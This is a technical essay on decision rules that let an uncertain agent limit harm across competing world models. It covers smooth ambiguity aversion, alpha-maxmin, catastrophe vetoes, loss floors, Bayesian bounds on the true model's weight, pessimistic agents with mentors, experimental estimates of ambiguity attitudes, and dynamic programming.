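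Under the smooth rule, the limit depends on the logarithm of the model's weight. Reducing the weight a thousandfold adds only 6.9/λ to the loss the model can fail to stop, but makes the averager's limit about a thousand times larger. So an agent that isn't sure of its weights can rely on the smooth limit much more than on the averager's. The smooth limit also stays about the same if someone splits a dissenting model into near-copies, because the copies all predict the loss and their combined weight doesn't change. Merging the dissenting model with others is more dangerous, because it can remove the predicted loss altogether.

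The drawback of this slow growth is that a crank theory can still block an action if it predicts a large enough loss. Suppose an action is worth 100 under every model except one, which has a weight of one in a billion and predicts a loss of 25. The action's average value is almost exactly 100, but at λ = 1 its smooth value is −4.28, so the agent keeps the default.

This would be absurd if a loss of 25 were an ordinary setback. The problem is using λ = 1 with gains of 100, because the agent then barely distinguishes a gain of 100 from a gain of 10. With λ = 0.01 the agent accepts the action, but its ceiling on losses predicted by a model with weight 1/10 rises from 2.30 to 230. The exponential rule can't both keep this ceiling low and take full account of large gains.

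Under the smooth rule, a large enough loss under any one model rules out an action, whatever the gains under the other models. The loss must be larger if the model has less weight. A smaller loss still lowers the action's value, but large enough gains under the other models can outweigh it. Alpha-maxmin has no such threshold when α is below 1, because a large enough gain under one model can outweigh any loss. All these limits apply to a single decision, and losses can add up over many.

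### A strict veto over catastrophes only

A designer may want an agent to accept small losses under one model but never a catastrophic one, even if that model has very little weight. Exponential φ can't guarantee this. If a model predicts a loss of K, the agent can still accept the action when the model's weight is below exp(−λK) and the other models predict large enough gains.

The same is true of any φ that is finite at −K. As the dissenting model's weight shrinks towards 0, the action's score approaches φ(B), which is above φ(0) if B is positive, so the agent accepts at some positive weight. A veto that holds at every positive weight requires φ to fall to minus infinity.

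The logarithm has this property. Klibanoff and colleagues use φ(x) = ln(x) in an example where every value is positive. Moving the curve to the left by K gives

φ(x) = ln(x + K)

which falls to minus infinity as x approaches −K. We can extend the rule by giving φ the value minus infinity at −K and below. Any model with positive weight can then block an action that it values at −K or less, because no finite score under the other models can make up for minus infinity.

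For losses smaller than K, the agent still weighs models against each other. With one dissenting model of weight μ_i, it accepts the action if

L ≤ K · [ 1 − (1 + B/K)^(−(1 − μ_i)/μ_i) ]

Suppose the catastrophe level K is 10 and the dissenting model has weight 1/10. If the other models predict gains of 1, an agent using the logarithmic rule accepts a loss of up to 5.76 under the dissenting model, compared with 9 under averaging. If they predict gains of 100, the limit rises to just below the catastrophe level. An exponential rule with λ = 0.23 has the same ceiling of 10 at this weight. If the dissenting model's weight is one in a million, the exponential ceiling rises to 60, while the logarithmic ceiling stays at 10.

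Like unanimity, the strict veto is vulnerable to crank theories and long lists of models, but less so, because few actions come near the catastrophe level under any model. The agent still has to be careful about which models it gives any weight.

The rule also departs from Klibanoff and colleagues' theorem, in which φ is continuous and finite at every attainable utility. An agent that follows their axioms always accepts some small enough probability that a bad model is correct in exchange for a gain, while an agent with a strict veto doesn't accept any.

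The veto applies to an action's expected utility under a model, not to its worst outcome. Suppose a disaster has utility −1,000, and one model gives it a 1 percent chance and predicts a gain of 1 otherwise. The action's expected utility under that model is −9.01. If K is 1,000, this is far from the catastrophe level, and the other models' estimates can outweigh it. For this model's estimate to block the action, the designer would have to set K at about 9.

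### When the default is uncertain too

The limits assume that the default is worth 0 under every model, which is often false. Suppose the default is a patient's current treatment, worth 10 if model 1 is correct and 0 if model 2 is correct, and the alternative is a milder treatment worth 1 in either case. Switching would lower the patient's utility by 9 if model 1 is correct, so under unanimity the patient stays on the current treatment.

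Maxmin switches, because the current treatment has a worst value of 0 and the mild one has a worst value of 1. With equal weights, the smooth rule at λ = 1 also switches:

| Rule | Current treatment | Mild treatment | Gain from switching, valued directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 | −6.5 |
| Smooth, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 1 | −8.31 |
| Maxmin | 0 | 1 | −9 |

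The smooth agent here accepts a loss of 9 under a model with weight 1/2, although the earlier formula would limit that loss to 0.69. The loss has no upper limit in this case. If the current treatment were worth 1,000 under model 1 instead of 10, the agent would still switch and the loss would be 999.

More caution makes the problem worse, because both rules penalize disagreement between models wherever it occurs, including disagreement about the default. The smooth agent switches from the current treatment to the new one once λ exceeds about 0.69, and an alpha-maxmin agent switches once α exceeds 0.9. The Caution condition of Gilboa and colleagues doesn't help, because it favors the sure option, which in this example is the new treatment.

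The fix is to apply each rule to an action's gain over the default under the same model, V_i(a) − V_i(d). Switching treatments has gains of −9 and 1, and the last column of the table gives each rule's value for this pair. All four rules now keep the current treatment. The default has a gain of 0 under every model, so the earlier limits hold again, with B as the largest gain over the default.

Scoring each option by its gain over the default doesn't change the ranking under averaging, because an option's average gain is its average value minus the default's average value. It also doesn't change the ranking under the exponential smooth rule or alpha-maxmin when the default has the same value under every model, because subtracting the same constant from every value doesn't affect either ranking.

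In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) apply maxmin to gains in this way. They consider a company or hospital that wants to replace its current policy using a limited batch of data. The data leave a set of possible models of the system, and the method picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the current one. If the true model is in the set, the new policy can't do worse than the old one in expectation. They also prove that the method reduces to ordinary maxmin when the effects of the current policy are known exactly.

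A common test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case. Suppose a new treatment is worth 11 under model 1 and 1 under model 2, while the current treatment is worth 10 and 0. The new treatment is better by 1 under both models, but it fails the test because its worst value, 1, is below the current treatment's best value, 10. Even the current treatment would fail if compared with itself. Comparing the two treatments under the same model avoids this problem.

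Randomizing can guarantee an expected gain when no single action does. In one example from Petrik and colleagues, the first action gains 1 under one model and 0 under the other, and the second does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected gain of 1/2 under both models. But for policies that involve a sequence of decisions, finding the best worst-case gain is NP-hard, so they propose an approximation that treats the effects of the current policy as known.

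When maxmin is applied to gains, one model that predicts a loss is still enough to block a change. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies treatment choices based on data in which hidden factors may have influenced who received the treatment, so the data give only a range for the average effect on each type of person. It proves that the best policy by worst-case gain keeps the existing decision whenever this range contains 0. If the range were −0.1 to 1, that policy would make no change, but an agent using alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 would value the change at 0.175 and make it.

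Using gains has a cost of its own, because an agent's choices can now depend on what its default happens to be. For alpha-maxmin this can lead to cycles. Suppose there are three options, each worth 0, 1 and 2 in a different order:

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Moving from P to Q gains 2 under model 1 and loses 1 under the others. At α = 0.6 the move is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent makes it. If Q then becomes the default, moving to R is also worth 0.2, and so is moving from R back to P. The agent would pay a small fee for each move and end up where it started. At α = 0.75 the same cycle can occur with five options arranged this way. One way to prevent the cycle is to keep measuring gains from the original default.

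The smooth rule can't produce such a cycle when φ is concave and the weights stay the same. A gain's smooth value is never above its average, so the agent makes a move only if the average gain is at least 0. If the gain varies across models with positive weight, the average must be above 0. The average gains around a cycle add up to 0, so the agent can't complete a cycle of moves whose gains vary in this way.

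### The weight of the true model

Each model has its own limit, but the agent's actual expected loss is the one under the true model. If the true model has weight μ*, any action the smooth rule accepts has an expected loss below ln(1/μ*)/λ under that model. If the true model has zero weight, the formula gives no limit. Alpha-maxmin's limit doesn't depend on weights, but it holds only if the true model is in the set.

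Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the danger with a committee in which each member estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. One unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members average their estimates, a correct member in the minority may fail to stop a harmful action. If they use the highest estimate, it will be at least as high as the correct one. Because some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues take the highest estimate only from theories with enough weight given the data.

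This works only if the true model keeps enough weight. When an agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, misleading evidence can lower the true model's weight. Such evidence is unlikely under the true model, however, and a short calculation shows how unlikely.

Let w be the true model's current weight. Suppose the next observation s has probability p*(s) under the true model and p̄(s) under the weighted average of all the models. By Bayes' rule, the new weight w′ satisfies

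1/w′ = (1/w) · p̄(s) / p*(s)

Since s really occurs with probability p*(s), the expected value of 1/w′ is

Σ_s p*(s) · (1/w) · p̄(s)/p*(s) = (1/w) · Σ_s p̄(s) ≤ 1/w

where the sums include only observations that are possible under the true model. So on average 1/w never increases, and a process with this property is called a supermartingale.

Now let μ* be the true model's starting weight, and let q be the probability that its weight ever falls to δ · μ* or lower. Imagine that we stop watching as soon as this happens. At that moment, 1/w is at least 1/(δμ*). Its expected value when we stop can't be more than its starting value of 1/μ*, so

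q · 1/(δμ*) ≤ 1/μ*, and therefore q ≤ δ

The chance that the true model ever loses 99 percent of its starting weight is thus at most 1 percent, however long the agent keeps learning. Bengio and colleagues prove this for data that need not be independent, and show that the bound can't be improved in general. The mathematician Jean Ville published the underlying inequality in 1939. It is usually quite tight in practice, according to the review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

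As a check, suppose the two models give a coin probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 of landing heads, their starting weights are equal, and the true probability is 1/4. Heads would lower the true model's weight, w, to 1/4, while tails would raise it to 3/4. The expected value of 1/w after one toss is therefore 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 4/3 = 2, the same as before the toss. The weight falls to 1/10 once heads lead tails by two. By the bound, the chance of this ever happening is at most 20 percent, and the exact chance is 1/9, or about 11 percent.

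Combining this result with the loss limit shows what the smooth rule guarantees to an agent that learns. With probability at least 1 − δ, no action it ever accepts has an expected loss under the true model of more than

[ ln(1/μ*) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ

For a starting weight of 1/10, a δ of 1 percent and λ = 1, the smooth agent's limit on harm is 6.91. If the true model's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001, an averager's limit rises from 9 to 999 when the other models predict gains of 1. Misleading evidence therefore weakens the smooth agent's protection much less than the averager's.

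Evidence can also improve the protection. If the observations are independent draws from the true model and all the models make different predictions, the true model's weight approaches 1 with probability 1. The limits on harm under averaging and the smooth rule then shrink towards 0, but the alpha-maxmin limit stays at B(1 − α)/α until the agent starts removing models from its set.

An agent that removes models may remove the true one. By the bound above, if it drops every model whose weight falls below 0.001, it has at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping a true model that started with weight 0.1. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) uses Ville's inequality in a similar way for a controller that takes measurements to find the true location among several candidates. The controller is safe as long as its list of candidates contains the true location. If the list becomes empty, the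 controller returns to the full list, which can only make it safer.

The argument holds even though the agent's own actions often determine what it observes, because the calculation for 1/w works for whichever action the agent takes next. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that the bound holds for any policy. Their idealized agent takes its models in order of weight, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the total, such as 95 percent, and applies maxmin to those. It can also ask a mentor to choose an action for it.

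The bound can be used to prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event. For each event in a broad class, the agent's list includes a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If the true model keeps its weight, the pessimistic model does too, and maxmin then leads the agent to avoid the event or ask the mentor.

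The designers don't need to know in advance which event would be a disaster. But the theorem covers harmless new events as well as harmful ones, so the agent gives up some useful innovations for safety. Under the smooth rule, a twin can block an action only if its weight is large enough for the loss it predicts. For example, if the true model's starting weight is 1/10 and the twin's is 1/1000, the twin must predict a loss of at least 6.91/λ to guarantee a rejection whatever gains the other models predict.

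A long list of models makes every guarantee based on weights harder to use. Bengio and colleagues tested their safeguard on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, with 1,024 possible theories given equal starting weights. An episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. To be 95 percent sure of never excluding the true theory, the safeguard needs a cutoff below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. With cutoffs close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. With moderate cutoffs, it performed much like a safeguard that averaged the theories.

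For the same list and the same 95 percent confidence, the smooth limit is 9.9/λ. If the list grew to a million equally weighted models, the limit would rise only to 16.8/λ. An agent can therefore use a long list under the smooth rule, which makes the true model more likely to be on it.

If the true model isn't among the agent's models, the agent has no guarantee. With independent observations, the weight goes to the models whose predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy. Those models may predict the observations well and still be wrong about an action the agent has never tried. A harmful action could then be acceptable under all of them, and even a strict veto wouldn't stop it.

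## Setting the parameters, and keeping a hard limit

A designer often knows how large a loss is tolerable before having any opinion about λ or α. Solving the limits on harm for these parameters turns the tolerable loss into a setting. Suppose no accepted action may have an expected loss of L or more under any model with a weight of at least m. A model with weight μ_i limits the smooth agent's losses to ln(1/μ_i)/λ, so the designer sets

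λ = ln(1/m) / L

Under alpha-maxmin, if gains never exceed B, losses stay at or below L under every model in the set when

α ≥ B / (B + L)

With m = 0.01, L = 2 and B = 100, the formulas give λ of about 2.3 and α of about 0.98.

Extending the smooth rule's protection to models with lower weight requires a smaller increase in λ than lowering the limit does. Reducing m from 0.01 to 0.001 raises λ from 2.3 to 3.5, while halving L raises it to 4.6. The choice of m should allow for misleading evidence, which can lower the true model's weight. For example, a true model that starts with a weight of 0.1 has at most a 10 percent chance of ever falling to 0.01.

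For alpha-maxmin, the risky parameter is B, the largest gain a model can predict. If one model predicts a gain of 1,000, an agent with α = 0.98 will accept an action even if the most pessimistic model predicts a loss of 20. The designer can prevent this by capping predicted gains at 100, but then the agent can't distinguish a gain of 100 from a gain of 1,000.

### Good actions that each setting rejects

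The smooth setting is easy to check by hand, because λ is exactly the natural logarithm of 10. The agent accepts an action if the weighted mean of 10^(−V_i) is at most 1. The following actions are each worth one amount under nine of ten equally weighted models and another under the tenth:

| Under nine models | Under the tenth | Average | Smooth, λ = 2.3 | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
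| 1 | −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 8.97 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −1.5 | 89.85 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −2.5 | 89.75 | −1.50 | −0.49 |

Alpha-maxmin rejects the first two actions because it allows a loss of at most 2 percent of the largest gain. For everyday decisions with small stakes, this limit is almost a strict veto.

The smooth rule accepts the first two actions but rejects the third, although its loss of 1.5 is within the designer's limit of 2. The designer set that limit for a model with a weight of 0.01. The model that predicts the loss here has a weight of 0.1, so its limit is 1, and for a model with a weight of one half the limit would be 0.3. Knowing that no model ever predicts a gain above 1 would hardly help, because the designer could then lower λ only to 2.25.

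The setting also distorts choices among acceptable actions. With ten equally weighted models, an action's smooth value is never more than 1 above its worst value. An action worth 100 under nine models and −0.1 under the tenth has a smooth value of 0.9, so the agent prefers a sure gain of 1. Few designers would want an agent to reject an action that averages almost 90 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

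### A floor under the average

Each setting has to prevent large losses and also determine how much ordinary disagreement between models matters. An older proposal controls large losses with a separate, explicit limit. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) sought an alternative to the minimax rule, which minimizes the largest expected loss. They suggested considering only procedures whose largest expected loss exceeds the minimax level by no more than a chosen amount, then picking the one with the lowest average loss under a prior guessed from experience.

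In terms of models and values, the agent maximizes

Σ_i μ_i · V_i(a), subject to min_i V_i(a) ≥ M − L

where M is the highest worst-case value that any available action offers. At L = 0 this is maxmin, with the average breaking ties, and for a very large L it is averaging. If no action guarantees more than the default does, M is 0 and the floor is −L. If some action guarantees a gain of 5 and L is 2, the floor rises to 3. A designer who only wants to limit losses relative to the default can instead fix the floor at −L.

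With a fixed floor of −2, the agent accepts the first three actions in the table and rejects the fourth. The floor limits the loss to 2 under every model on the list, however small that model's weight and however large the gains under the others. Neither softened rule guarantees this. At λ = 2.3, the smooth rule can accept an action that loses almost 6 under a model with a weight of one in a million, and the alpha-maxmin limit fails if B is too low.

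One drawback is that a crank theory can still block an action by predicting a loss of 2.1. Another is that the agent shows no caution above the floor. For example, it accepts an action worth 0.3 under nine models and −2 under the tenth, because the average is 0.07. Both softened rules reject this action, and most people probably would too.

A designer can fix the second problem by replacing the average with the smooth value and keeping the floor. Because the floor stops the large losses, λ can be much lower. At λ = 0.5, an agent with a floor of −2 still accepts the first three actions and rejects the fourth, but it also rejects the marginal one, whose smooth value is −0.09. The third action's smooth value is 3.1, compared with −0.5 at λ = 2.3. This combination seems better than either softened rule alone for an agent that needs a firm limit.

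An agent that can randomize can get around the floor. Suppose the floor is −2 and an action is worth 100 under nine models and −20 under the tenth. The action fails. But if the agent takes it with probability 1/10 and otherwise keeps the default, the lottery is worth 10 under nine models and −2 under the tenth, so it passes, with an average of 8.8. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the floor to each action the agent might end up taking, not only to the lottery.

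### Pessimism over the most probable models

A floor can stop only the harms that some model on the list predicts. A longer list helps, but if it includes a model that predicts disaster for every action, no new action will pass. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids this by applying maxmin only to the most probable models, whose combined weight must exceed a chosen share β.

A model with a weight above 1 − β is never left out, so it always has a strict veto. With ten equally weighted models and β = 0.95, all ten remain and the rule is ordinary maxmin. Whether a lighter model has a veto depends on where the cutoff falls.

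An agent this pessimistic could easily get stuck, so it has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behavior, with probabilities equal to their weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both models were correct. The mentor chooses the action if that value exceeds the agent's own best worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's best worst-case value is 0.

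The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let w_E be the starting weight of the true model's twin, which predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time, except perhaps when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

The bound holds even for events that the designers wouldn't recognize immediately.

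However, a useful guarantee requires a β very close to 1. If the twin starts with a weight of 1/1000, β = 0.95 gives a bound of −49, which guarantees nothing. A 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the true model could gain weight if the mentor acted alone for a while at the start. If its weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the twin's would rise in proportion to 0.009, and a β of about 0.9999 would be enough. The agent would still have to consider almost everything it finds remotely possible.

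The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true model is on the list, which may be infinite but must be countable.
- The list contains every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a program can also detect the event within similar limits. This ensures that the twin is on the list.
- The rewards the agent really receives always stay above some positive number, although models may predict a reward of 0.

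Assuming also that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to 0. The agent can also outperform the mentor rather than simply imitate it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

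These performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes. Computing the agent's choices is also infeasible unless the list of models is very simple. However, the designers get protection against disasters they haven't thought of, which no choice of λ, α or L provides by itself, and they don't have to put a number on how bad a disaster would be. They do need a mentor they trust, because the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing a disaster.

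### What experiments find about people

Instead of starting from a tolerable loss, a designer might try to copy people's attitudes to ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* estimates these attitudes from choices in an earlier experiment, reported in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014). The subjects were 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. In each of 50 rounds, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, while the other two had unknown chances that added up to 2/3. Prices changed from round to round, and each person received the payoff from one randomly chosen round.

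A subject could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts in the two unknown accounts. In the worst-best analysis, the models are all the ways of dividing the 2/3 probability between these accounts. The rule gives weight (2/3)α to the account with the smaller payoff and (2/3)(1 − α) to the one with the larger payoff. At α = 1/2, this is ordinary expected utility with three equally likely accounts.

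*Ever since Ellsberg* asks how much of each budget one would have to remove before a subject's choices became consistent with the rule, without assuming any particular shape for the utility function. A perfect fit has a score of 1. The average score is highest just above α = 1/2 and falls to between 0.62 and 0.65 when α is close to 0 or 1. For individual subjects, the best-fitting α is nearly always below 0.65, with few values under 0.45. (Where several values fit equally well, the analysis picks the one closest to 1/2, which makes people look somewhat more neutral.)

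For 42.9 percent of subjects, this rule fits their choices better than the assumption that they treat all three accounts as equally likely without necessarily maximizing expected utility. It fits worse for 44.8 percent, and the two tie for the rest.

Ahn and colleagues assumed a specific utility function and estimated α for each person. The mean was 0.515, 90 percent of the estimates were between 0.397 and 0.706, and none was 1. For 65.6 percent of the subjects, α was not significantly different from 1/2. Another 24.7 percent were significantly ambiguity averse, and 9.7 percent were significantly ambiguity seeking.

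Studies using other methods have found much more ambiguity aversion. Ahn and colleagues note that only about 20 percent of the subjects in Halevy's experiment counted as neutral, but that analysis didn't allow for random errors in people's choices. Paying for one randomly chosen bet can also reduce the measured aversion. A subject who bets on black in one task and yellow in another has in effect tossed a coin between them, which removes the ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* cites a study by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li in which this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion. The effect is probably smaller with 50 varied budgets, because subjects didn't know which prices were coming and could hardly plan such a hedge.

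For the smooth rule, Ahn and colleagues gave equal weight to every possible division of the 2/3 and allowed only ambiguity-averse or neutral attitudes. The median λ was 0.020, and a tenth of the subjects had values above 0.5. Utilities in that analysis all lie between −1 and 0, so a λ of 0.020 lowers an option's value by at most 0.0025, which means the typical subject was very close to averaging.

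Experiments give conflicting evidence about which form describes people better. Some of Ahn and colleagues' subjects held exactly equal amounts in the two unknown accounts over a range of prices. The worst-best form predicts this when α is above 1/2, but the smooth rule predicts that it should almost never happen. But *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2019) found more support for the smooth rule in an experiment based on the dispute about tossing a coin between two urns.

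Their subjects bet on a card from a deck of five black and five red cards. The number of spades was either 1 or 4, and so was the number of hearts, depending on two separate draws from a bag of numbered balls in an unknown mix. Subjects valued three bets with a prize of €20: one on spades, one on hearts, and a mixture in which either suit led to a roll of a die with an even chance of winning. These are the chances of winning:

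| Deck | Bet on spades | Bet on hearts | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 spade, 1 heart | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 spade, 4 hearts | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 spades, 1 heart | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 4 spades, 4 hearts | 40% | 40% | 40% |

As with the two urns, an alpha-maxmin agent is indifferent among the three bets, while an ambiguity-averse smooth agent prefers the mixture, which evens out the two equally likely middle decks. Cubitt and colleagues inferred each preference from the sure amounts subjects considered as good as the bets. Among subjects sensitive to ambiguity, the smooth rule had more support than alpha-maxmin, especially among those averse to it.

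Van de Kuilen, Cubitt and Mukerji also used the smooth rule to measure how much people would pay to avoid ambiguity. They estimated each subject's beliefs and attitudes, and found that both varied widely between people. On average, subjects were about as sensitive to ambiguity as to risk.

### Why these measurements don't settle the setting

An estimate of α depends on the model set that the analyst assumes. The mean of 0.515 is based on the assumption that subjects considered every division of the 2/3 possible. A strict maxmin agent who put the chance of each unknown account between 32.3 and 34.3 percent would make the same choices as an agent with that α and the full range. So the finding that nobody had an α of 1 shows only that nobody applied maxmin to the full range of possibilities, and some subjects may have applied it to a narrower range.

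Estimates of λ have a similar problem, because the data can't separate λ from the scale of utility. A designer can't use a λ of 0.020, estimated on a scale that ends at 0, to decide what λ should be when gains reach 100.

The stakes were also very different. Each account could hold at most 100 tokens worth 50 cents each, so subjects could win no more than $50, and they could not lose money. People who are nearly neutral about winning $10 or $20 may be far more cautious about a medical treatment or an irreversible action. An agent with the average subject's α of 0.515 would accept a loss of 94 under nine models in exchange for a gain of 100 under the tenth. Even at α = 0.706, which only one subject in twenty exceeded, it would accept a loss of 42.

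Even a perfect measurement would only describe what people do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that caution with urns is a habit carried over from situations where other people set the odds. If so, a designer has no reason to copy it where nobody sets them. If people are instead cautious because they distrust the model weights, the right amount of caution depends on how good the weights are, and a student's distrust of a bag of numbered balls is little guide to that. Measured attitudes are more useful when an agent makes small choices for a particular person, who may well want it to share their preference for known odds. For large losses, the designer still has to ask the people who would bear them what value of L they could accept.

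## Repeated decisions and learning

Choosing λ so that no accepted action can lose more than L limits the loss from each decision but not the total. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 and the ten equally weighted models used earlier is offered a hundred bets, one after another. Each bet is worth 1 under the same nine models and −1.9 under the tenth. For a single bet of this kind, the smooth rule allows a loss of up to 1.90 under the tenth model, so the agent accepts all hundred. If the tenth model is right, the agent's total expected loss is 190.

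Suppose the agent is now offered the hundred bets as one package, worth 100 under nine models and −190 under the tenth. The agent refuses, because it never accepts a loss above 2.30 under a model with weight 1/10. The package has a smooth value of −187.7, although each bet on its own has a smooth value just above 0. The agent would refuse even two of the bets together, which have a smooth value of −1.52.

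Unanimity avoids this problem because if every accepted action is worth at least 0 under every model, so is any sum of them. The guarantee for one decision therefore extends to any number of decisions. With a fixed floor of −2, however, an agent can accept a loss of 1.9 a hundred times and lose 190 in total.

Alpha-maxmin accepts a hundred copies of a bet exactly when it accepts one, because multiplying all of an action's values by a hundred also multiplies its worst and best cases by a hundred. The rule is therefore consistent here, but it doesn't limit the total loss. At α = 0.75, it rejects the bet above, whether offered one copy or a hundred. It accepts a bet worth 1 under nine models and −0.3 under the tenth, which it values at 0.025. It also accepts a hundred of these, which it values at 2.5, although they lose 30 under the tenth model.

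Even this consistency can fail when the bets differ. Suppose there are three models, and one bet is worth 1, −0.3 and −0.3 under them, while another is worth −0.3, 1 and −0.3. The alpha-maxmin agent accepts either bet on its own. Together the bets are worth 0.7, 0.7 and −0.6, and the agent refuses the pair because it values it at −0.275.

### Keeping a tally, or watching the results

An agent can keep the smooth rule's ceiling on its total losses if it keeps a tally. For each model i, let T_i be the sum of the values of all the actions it has accepted so far. It then accepts a new action only if adding it doesn't lower the smooth value of the total. With exponential φ, this is the same as judging the new action by itself with weights proportional to

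μ_i · exp(−λ · T_i)

After the first bet, the tenth model's weight for this purpose rises from 0.10 to 0.67. The agent would take a second bet with a gain of 1 only if the loss under the tenth model were at most 0.27. However many actions it considers, its total expected loss under that model stays below 2.30. The drawback is that earlier decisions affect later ones, so an agent that is close to its loss limit under one model will turn down good actions that an agent with no earlier decisions would accept.

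Feedback can also greatly reduce the agent's losses if the tenth model is right. Suppose each bet pays either 3 or −3 units of utility, with a 2/3 chance of winning under nine models and an 18.3 percent chance under the tenth, so the expected values are still 1 and −1.9. If the agent loses the first bet, the tenth model's weight rises to 0.21 and the agent stops betting. If the tenth model is right, the agent takes fewer than two bets on average, and its expected total loss is below 3.5, compared with 190 without feedback.

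Accumulated damage is therefore most dangerous when results are slow, noisy or hidden. If an agent does a little damage each day and no sign of it appears for years, updating the weights it puts on its models doesn't help.

### Planning backwards from the last decision

Evaluating complete plans is the safest way to avoid conflicts between single decisions and packages of decisions, but there are usually far too many plans to evaluate. Dynamic programming instead works backward from the end. It finds the best value the agent can get from each later situation, or *state*, and uses these values as the payoffs of the step before. This gives the right answer only if the agent can calculate the value of a whole plan one step at a time.

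Few decision rules allow dynamic programming. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects known rewards, discounted over time, but is unsure of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each model supplies a full set of these probabilities, so a plan has one value under each model. A decision rule turns the distribution of those values into a single number. They assume that this number depends only on the distribution and never falls when a plan's value rises under some models and falls under none.

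They prove that if one model is correct throughout, the only such rules that satisfy the equations of dynamic programming in every problem of this kind are ranking plans by their worst case and ranking them by their best case. If the correct model is redrawn independently at every step, averaging also satisfies the equations, but no intermediate rule does.

The proof first shows that any rule that works must respect scaling, meaning that multiplying a plan's values by a positive number multiplies its overall value by the same number. The rule must also add up across independent sources of uncertainty. Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved that a monotone rule that adds up in this way is a mixture of exponential rules with different values of λ, including the limits where λ is plus or minus infinity. The scaling requirement then excludes every exponential rule from the mixture except the worst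 case, the best case and the average.

Scaling can make an agent using the exponential rule reverse its own plan. Suppose the agent has a known 1/2 chance of reaching a fork, where it can take a sure 1.5 or an action whose value under the models is spread evenly from 0 to 4. At λ = 1, the action's smooth value at the fork is 1.40, so the agent takes the sure 1.5. At the start, the 1/2 chance halves the stakes, which makes the agent less cautious. A plan to take the action is then worth between 0 and 2, depending on the model, and its smooth value is 0.84, while a plan to take the sure 1.5 is worth only 0.75. The agent therefore plans to take the action but changes its mind on arrival, although it has learned nothing about which model is right.

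Alpha-maxmin respects scaling, so this step does not rule it out. But the rule must also respect products, and alpha-maxmin does not. Suppose the agent has to pass a gate before it can win a prize worth 1. The chance of passing and the chance of winning afterwards can each be anything from 0 to 1, independently of each other. The chance of doing both can also be anything from 0 to 1, so at α = 3/4 the whole plan is worth 1/4. Working backwards, the agent values the position behind the gate at 1/4. Before the gate, it has an unknown chance of getting something worth 1/4, so it values the plan at 1/16. It would therefore refuse a sure 0.1 in place of the plan when evaluating the plan as a whole, but accept it when working backwards. In general, the two values are 1 − α and (1 − α)², which are equal only when α is 0 or 1.

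### Why averaging fails when the model is fixed

Averaging is on the list only when the model keeps changing, even though an averager is the standard example of an agent that sticks to its plans. Benyamine and colleagues give an example with a single policy. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step it begins in the starting state. It stays there with an unknown probability X and otherwise moves to a state with no reward. X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each reward is worth half as much as the one before.

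If X is fixed, the average value is 2 · ln 2, or about 1.39. The backward calculation takes the first reward and adds half the average chance of staying times the value of staying:

1 + ½ · ½ · 1.39 ≈ 1.35

The numbers differ because an agent still in the starting state has evidence that X is high, and the calculation ignores this evidence. If X is redrawn at every step, staying is not evidence about the next draw, so the value is 4/3 and the equation holds exactly.

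The averager can fix this by including its current model weights in the state. Each state then combines a location with what the agent has learned so far, and backward planning works again. The theorem rules out only dynamic programming over the original states. For a smooth agent that judges whole plans, the enlarged state also needs something like the tally, since its later choices depend on how much it already has at stake under each model. In both cases the number of states grows quickly. Averaging over a list of fixed models is NP-hard over the original states, while the version with redrawn models takes polynomial time.

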